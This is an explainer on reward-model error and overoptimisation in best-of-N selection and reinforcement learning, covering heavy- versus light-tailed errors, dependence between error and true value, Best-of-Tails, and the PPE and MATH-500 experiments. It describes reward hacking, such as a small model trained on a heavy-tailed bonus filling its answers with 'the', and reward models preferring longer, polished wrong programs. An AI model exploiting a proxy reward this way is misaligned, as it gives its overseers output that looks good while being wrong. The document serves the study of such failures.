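*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or check that its parameters stay stable as the threshold changes. Such a fit would be more systematic, but it might also fail to show whether the error's tail is heavy enough to bring average V back to its ordinary level. Its shape parameter is positive for power laws but approaches zero for both normal and lognormal tails, even though a lognormal error is heavy enough to have this effect.

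Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for high-scoring texts. The best one scored 2.24, and Llama would have written it with a probability of about e^(−1340). If the reward distribution had a sufficiently heavy tail, a model could greatly raise its average reward by occasionally producing such texts while staying close to its original behaviour. But producing this text 1% of the time would raise the average by only 0.026 and result in a KL divergence of 13.35, the same as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers.

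The paper gives this gain as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.019. The printed result is correct if Llama's average reward was −0.3329, because the difference is then 2.2377 + 0.3329.

### Reconciling light tails with the decline

Do light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors? They do if the error is independent of V. Let m be the median of V. At least half of all answers have V of m or more, and any of these scores above t if its error exceeds t − m, so

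P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t − m)

The tail of the error therefore can't be much heavier than that of the score. This argument fails if the error and the true value aren't independent. Suppose that every overrated answer is bad in proportion to its error, so that V = −X + Z, where X is heavy-tailed and Z is an independent normal variable. The score is then Z, which is normal however heavy the tail of the error is. Selecting on the score still raises average V in this example, but the heavy tail of the error can't be detected from the scores. Kwa and colleagues mention that two heavy tails could produce a light-tailed score, but consider it unlikely in practice.

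Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall of V in Gao's experiments to dependence between error and V, perhaps because the answers with the largest errors have features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might have found a heavy tail in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones don't.

Gao's results are evidence against heavy tails in OpenAI's models. The proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although no simple formula fitted them well. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, d grows by 30%, while the winning score, measured from the average, rises by 32% if scores are normal and by 63% if they are exponential. It more than quadruples if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3. Growth in proportion to d therefore suggests a nearly normal tail, which leaves dependence as the better explanation.

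Heavy-tailed errors can do damage when researchers add them on purpose. Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The proxy reward passed a billion, and the answers filled up with "the". The damage also depends on the training method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports an experiment that added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the scores of a real reward model. The training method penalized large increases in the probability of individual answers more severely than KL divergence does, and true reward kept rising with proxy reward over the whole range tested.

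*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also found light tails, in the scores that a Skywork reward model gave to a 1-billion-parameter model's work on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The full distributions were lopsided and often had several peaks, but in all nine additional examples the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve. Such a small model probably gets most of these problems wrong, in which case V is nearly constant and the tail of the scores is close to the tail of the error. However, the top 20% is a broad definition of a tail, and best-of-N with N = 1,000 depends mostly on the top 0.1%.

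### What a histogram of scores cannot show

Even a perfectly measured histogram of scores doesn't show how a high score divides between V and X. If the true value V is Cauchy and the error X is normal, swapping the two distributions leaves the distribution of their sum unchanged, so no amount of data on scores alone can tell the two cases apart. But with the scales used earlier, the average V at a score of 10 is 9.8 when V is Cauchy and 0.2 when V is normal.

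Rescaling the scores can also change their tail without changing which answer best-of-N picks. Comparing the tails of V and the error therefore makes sense only in the units of V. If V is the share of tests that a program passes, it lies between 0 and 1, and a raw reward score such as 12 has no natural conversion into those units.

Rescaling the reward matters for reinforcement learning because training maximises the average score, which depends on more than how outputs rank. Kwa and colleagues note that capping a heavy-tailed reward can prevent the failure they describe but can also create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take account of the size of very large gains or losses.

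For answers that are either right or wrong, there is a quantity that doesn't depend on the scale. Let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of the scores of right and wrong answers. The odds that an answer with score s is right are the odds in the whole population multiplied by

f₁(s)/f₀(s)

Stretching the score scale changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Gui and colleagues use this ratio instead of the additive model. If it falls below 1 at the top of the range, the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. Estimating the ratio requires graded answers, while plotting a histogram of scores does not.

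### "Heavy" in Best-of-Tails

In *Best-of-Tails*, published in March 2026, Hsu, Lei and Chen present a method meant to work without grades. They rescale proxy scores so that the maximum is 1 and measure how far each answer falls below it. They assume that the probability of falling short by at most g is about g^(1/κ), and call the tail heavy when κ is large.

"Heavy" has a different meaning here from the usual one. At κ = 2, 32% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, while at κ = 0.1 only one in 10 billion does. A large κ thus means that many answers score close to the maximum, whereas a heavy tail in the usual sense means that a few answers score far above the rest. Any score with a maximum is light-tailed by the usual definition. Rescaling the score to 1/(1 − score) connects the two meanings, because the rescaled score has a power-law tail with exponent 1/κ. This is why Hsu and colleagues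 can estimate κ with the Hill estimator.

Hsu and colleagues estimated κ for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, using 1,024 answers to each. The estimates varied widely, with a median that appears to be 0.1. Their method selects almost as aggressively as best-of-N when κ is small and more cautiously when it is large. They report that, across a range of models and tasks, it did better than always using one rule. They acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

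A large κ does not by itself show that the reward model is wrong. Answers may crowd near the top because the question is easy and most of them are right, or because the reward model gives high scores to many bad ones. The method may still help on average if the second case is common.

In these experiments, the true value of best-of-N's choice often fell at large N, including on mathematics problems. The tests used four proxy reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters and went up to N = 1,024. But Gui and colleagues found no statistically clear decline in mathematics up to N = 256 when their four reward models were given both question and answer, and Yano and colleagues found overall accuracy still rising at N = 8,192. These results probably differ because of the quality of the reward models as well as the number of draws, so none of them can be assumed to apply to reward models in general.

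### 65 pairs of tasks and reward models

Gui and colleagues also analysed PPE, a public collection of graded answers written by four language models from 2024. Its five tasks cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Each task has about 500 questions, with 32 answers per question. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gives 65 combinations.

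For each pair, they compared the share of right answers among the four top-scoring answers to a question with the share among all 32. The top four did worse in only six pairs, all of them on the programming task, MBPP+:

| Reward model | How often a right program outscores a wrong one | Accuracy of top four minus average (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
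| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For the last four models, a wrong program usually outscores a right one, so even picking the higher-scoring of two answers makes results worse. Their problem therefore extends beyond the tail. An error independent of true value could not cause this, and the losses for Starling and InternLM2 7B are much too large to be chance.

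Starling is the reward model whose scores for Llama's texts had looked nearly normal to Kwa and colleagues. Those texts were not programs, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they show that a nearly normal histogram on one task guarantees little about another, and they support the view that dependence is the more pressing danger.

The failures also depend on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four answers were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The top answers chosen by the other five reward models were also more accurate than average for some language models and less accurate for others. A reward model that passes a test with one language model may therefore fail with another.

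The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more often free of syntax errors and more often accompanied by an explanation. They less often contained repeated examples or tests. This fits a reward model that judges code by its appearance, but Gui and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. As a check, they ran a scorer that simply favours long answers, and it performed badly at the top of its ranking on all five tasks.

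Thirty-two answers per question are too few to detect a defect that affects only the top 1% of scores, or to determine what kind of tail the errors have. The 59 pairs without a bad top are known to be safe only up to about N = 32.

### The same answers in four formats

For a closer look at one failure, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, the MATH-500 set. They then changed only what the reward model saw. For the reward model Tulu-3 8B, the results were:

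| What Tulu saw | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one | Accuracy of top 1% minus average (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the loss of 6.0 points is statistically clear. The missing question explains little of it, because the decline nearly vanished when a placeholder replaced the question (third row), even though Tulu still wasn't given the problem. The unfamiliar layout of the answer-only test, which put the answer where the user's message normally goes, may have caused much of the loss.

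In the failing format, the 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer. A Skywork reward model showed no statistically clear decline in any of the four formats. Every test used the same answers from the language model, so the shape of the error depends on the whole set-up, including the layout of the input, and not on the reward model alone.

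### Predicting which pairs will fail

A developer would like to know in advance where a limit on N is worthwhile. For each of the 65 pairs in PPE, Gui and colleagues split the questions into two halves. They used one half to choose a limit on N and the other to test whether it improved accuracy over N = 32, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight of which were on the programming task.

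They then compared three warning signs, each measured on the half used to choose the limit. Each sign's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test where the limit helped as riskier than a randomly chosen test where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Warning sign | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy among the top four answers, relative to average | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
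| Wrong answers often outscoring right ones | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Wide spread among the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The spread of the top scores, the only sign that needs no grades, was no better than guessing. This result is expected if the shape of the scores doesn't determine how they divide between V and error. It doesn't directly test Best-of-Tails, which requires scores with a known maximum.

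The two signs that use grades did about equally well, and the difference could be due to chance. In principle, a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail on the highest-scoring answers, as some of Gui and colleagues' simulated models did. In PPE, the reward models that failed on those answers also ranked ordinary answers poorly, so a standard accuracy test would have caught them.

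In the six failing pairs, limiting N where the top four looked bad raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, compared with always using N = 32. Over all 65 pairs, the gain was 0.85 points. A gentler rule, which picks at random among all 32 answers but favours higher-ranked ones, gained nearly as much in the failing pairs.
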